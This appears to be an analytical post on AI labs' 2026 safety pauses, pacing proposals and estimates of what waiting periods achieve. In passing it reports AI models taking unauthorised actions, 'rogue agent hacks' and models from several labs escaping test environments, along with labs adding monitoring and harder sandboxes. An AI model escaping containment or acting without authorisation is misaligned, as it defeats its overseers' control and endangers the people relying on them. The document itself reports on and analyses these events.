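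In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, The Next Web doubted that the pause would last under commercial pressure, as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also noted that nobody outside the company had the power to declare the safeguards inadequate and keep the pause in force. The US government's process for reviewing new models was voluntary.

The framework's wording largely supports this reading. The April 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the company did not turn a ban into a release condition in August 2026.

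Astra's rating led to a short, conditional pause in some of OpenAI's work, but the level was an upgrade point for work that already met the new controls. The pause was short partly because engineers knew how to build most of what was missing, such as isolated test environments, encryption and more monitoring. OpenAI did not have to choose between waiting for years and changing its rule, a choice Anthropic had faced over protecting its models from state-backed hackers.

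OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models could do. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. By then it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its second Critical model.

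## Have developers slowed down when no level required it?

Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026, although it had dropped its commitment to pause that February and nothing in its policy appears to have required the delays. It kept a model from the public in April, paused some training in the summer, and in November put off training its next model and held back new releases. OpenAI also halted some training in the summer, because of a security incident rather than a safety level. If developers stop mainly because their leaders decide to, the wording of the levels matters less than either side assumed in 2023.

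### Before November

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting such flaws for a general release. The thresholds in its policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks, so no level could have required this restriction.

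Anthropic later made a similar decision about Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic judged the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk to release to the public. It released a version with safeguards, called Fable, which the US government then restricted. The center pointed out that Fable could also endanger national security if people could easily get past its safeguards.

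In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company then paused training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the pauses covered only some training environments, and that Anthropic used the time to install real-time monitoring and make its test environments harder to escape. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set security criteria for the reassigned teams to meet.

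Anthropic disclosed these pauses only at the start of September. In mid-August it had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models. That statement may be compatible with the pauses, since they were partial, but an outsider in August would have had little reason to think that Anthropic had stopped training anything.

### From dangerous models to the speed of development

Over the same months, Anthropic began to argue that safeguards on each model were not enough. In June it called for a way to slow or pause AI development, and Amodei asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for unsafe releases to be blocked or reversed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense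 competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that progress would "still seem fast" even after a slowdown.

Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October included a plan to write a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company thought policies meant to stop the deployment of dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research.

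Safety levels had mostly not limited how fast companies develop AI, since a company that always has the required protections ready can go as fast as it likes. If AI does much of the research, the company might pass through several levels before anyone has learned how well the first level's safeguards work.

### The delays announced in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

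Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic's last step was a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

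*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers kept access to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which were released on 9 November. But Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

| Step | Did Anthropic's policy require it? | What ends it |
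|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining in January instead of November | No | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security; it may extend the delay |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models | Probably not | Filters that Anthropic considers good enough |
| Limiting staff use of one model | No | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Waiting before using a new model for capabilities research | No | 14 days |

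Anthropic had declared on 10 November that it met its threshold for AI research, so the threshold could have influenced the training delay. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, meeting that threshold commits the company to the safety projects on its roadmap and to outside review of its reports, but not to a halt in training.

Neither of the policy's two promises to delay seems to have applied. One applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of a race between competitors only months apart. The other applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. That would have been difficult to argue after a summer in which, as CyberScoop notes, models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself escaped from test environments.

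Still, the delay has the same aims as the policy's industry-wide recommendations at this threshold, which are security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat and a strong argument that models do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic may have been voluntarily following part of its own advice, though six weeks of work is unlikely to provide security against the strongest states.

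The release pause is closer to the old kind of rule, since Anthropic is holding back models until a safeguard is ready. Version 3.4 requires the company to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it used for ASL-3. If the filters had fallen below that standard, the policy would have required Anthropic to repair them. But the problem Amodei described was that more capable models needed something better.

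### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project thinks the training delay will gain very little time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit wants to slow research and postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It has built a model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in this model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

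The six-week delay shrinks to a few days largely because Anthropic continues its other research. A training run that starts in January can use better methods discovered since November, so the finished model may be almost as capable as one that started training on time and then benefited from later improvements. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

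The project's estimate implies that more than 90 percent of the 42 days disappears. Both statements can be true because Amodei was writing about the delay to Anthropic's work, while Lifland was writing about when AI becomes dangerous, which may depend more on later models.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to each new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

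| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumes that the wait stays in place throughout the period of accelerating progress. For the 60–90 day version, he also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Even then, the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

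These gains are far smaller than the "extra year or two" before critical capabilities that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

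But the estimates measure only when capabilities arrive, and Anthropic delayed training mainly to prepare its protections. Nobody can steal the new model's weights before it exists, and if the security team uses the six weeks well, the model will be better protected from its first day, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. The value of the delay therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic finishes by January, which the AI Futures Project's figure does not measure.

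### Slowing without stopping

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and companies could build it safely. But he also wrote that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The two statements are consistent if "pausing" means a general halt, but Anthropic's delays show that a company can halt particular parts of its work.

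Amodei's proposals for legislation bring back much of what Anthropic had dropped. He suggested that governments could control the pace by limiting the computing power used for AI research, or by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds until safety and security improve to match. CyberScoop reports that he was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Defenders of safety levels made the same argument in 2023. Amodei apparently still likes the conditional pause if a government imposes it on everyone.

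Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to compete regardless, the group would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

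In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) challenges the idea that one company cannot pause alone. He proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too, while moving staff to alignment and products. The company would resume training if the pause failed to persuade others. He argues that one company can pause more easily than a group of rivals can, because it can define the pause around its own teams and projects.

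Anthropic's delay has some of these features, including the transfer of staff, but it lets smaller-scale research continue and doesn't depend on whether others join. Irving also warns against assuming that companies will readily promise to pause if others do. Keeping such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do. Anthropic's promises to delay under certain competitive conditions have the same weakness.

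Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with several of Amodei's legislative proposals but doubts the strategy behind them. Amodei believes a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pulls rivals towards building superintelligence faster, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate" for the danger. He also rejects the assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. On this view, a six-week delay can be sensible and still leave the company on a path it should not be taking.

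### Habits built by the levels, or leaders' discretion

Years of working with safety levels may have built the tests and habits that made these delays possible. The release pause is the best evidence for this. Karnofsky credits ASL-3 with much of the strength of Anthropic's misuse filters. Anthropic finished the jailbreak-finding system on its roadmap in October, and by the end of November Anthropic had judged the filters inadequate. It is unclear whether the new system revealed the problem, but Anthropic could not have made that judgement without filters and a way to test them.

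The limit on staff use is another example of a slowdown that no level required. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's review process before internal deployment. In 2023, such a review would have been part of how the company decided whether a model had reached a level. The review can still lead staff to stop and examine a model, even though the policy no longer requires them to halt work after a bad result.

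The other cases support this explanation less well. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of an ability that its levels did not cover. After the summer's incidents, it paused some training for much the same reason as OpenAI, which had a different framework. In both pauses, the models' unexpected behaviour seems to have mattered more than either company's levels.

There is also good evidence that discretion replaced rules. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Mowshowitz wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". In November the company chose which work to delay, for how long, and what would count as enough progress. It chose six weeks, a delay it could absorb in a race where competitors were months apart. Its old expectation of security against states could have required a delay of years. It will also try a 14-day wait, although its chief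 executive suggested that the law require at least 60 days.

But Anthropic announced no halt to training under the old rules either, though they could have required one for 29 months. In the nine months since it dropped that requirement, it has disclosed two delays to training. Dropping the requirement probably didn't cause the delays, because models had become much more capable and people outside the company were demanding more caution.

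Some of that pressure came just before the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Leaders who slow down under such pressure may speed up again when it fades. The delay did not frighten investors, at least at first. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

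Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause delays work that would otherwise have gone ahead. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. METR and two other organisations now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, who may be able to settle such questions if they can publish what they find.

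What Anthropic does in January will be a better test. It has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, and its framework on pace is due on January 15. If the company publishes the standard it wants to meet and keeps waiting when it falls short, its discretion will have worked much like the old conditional pause. If it restarts training after the scheduled six weeks without saying what improved, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the delay achieved anything.
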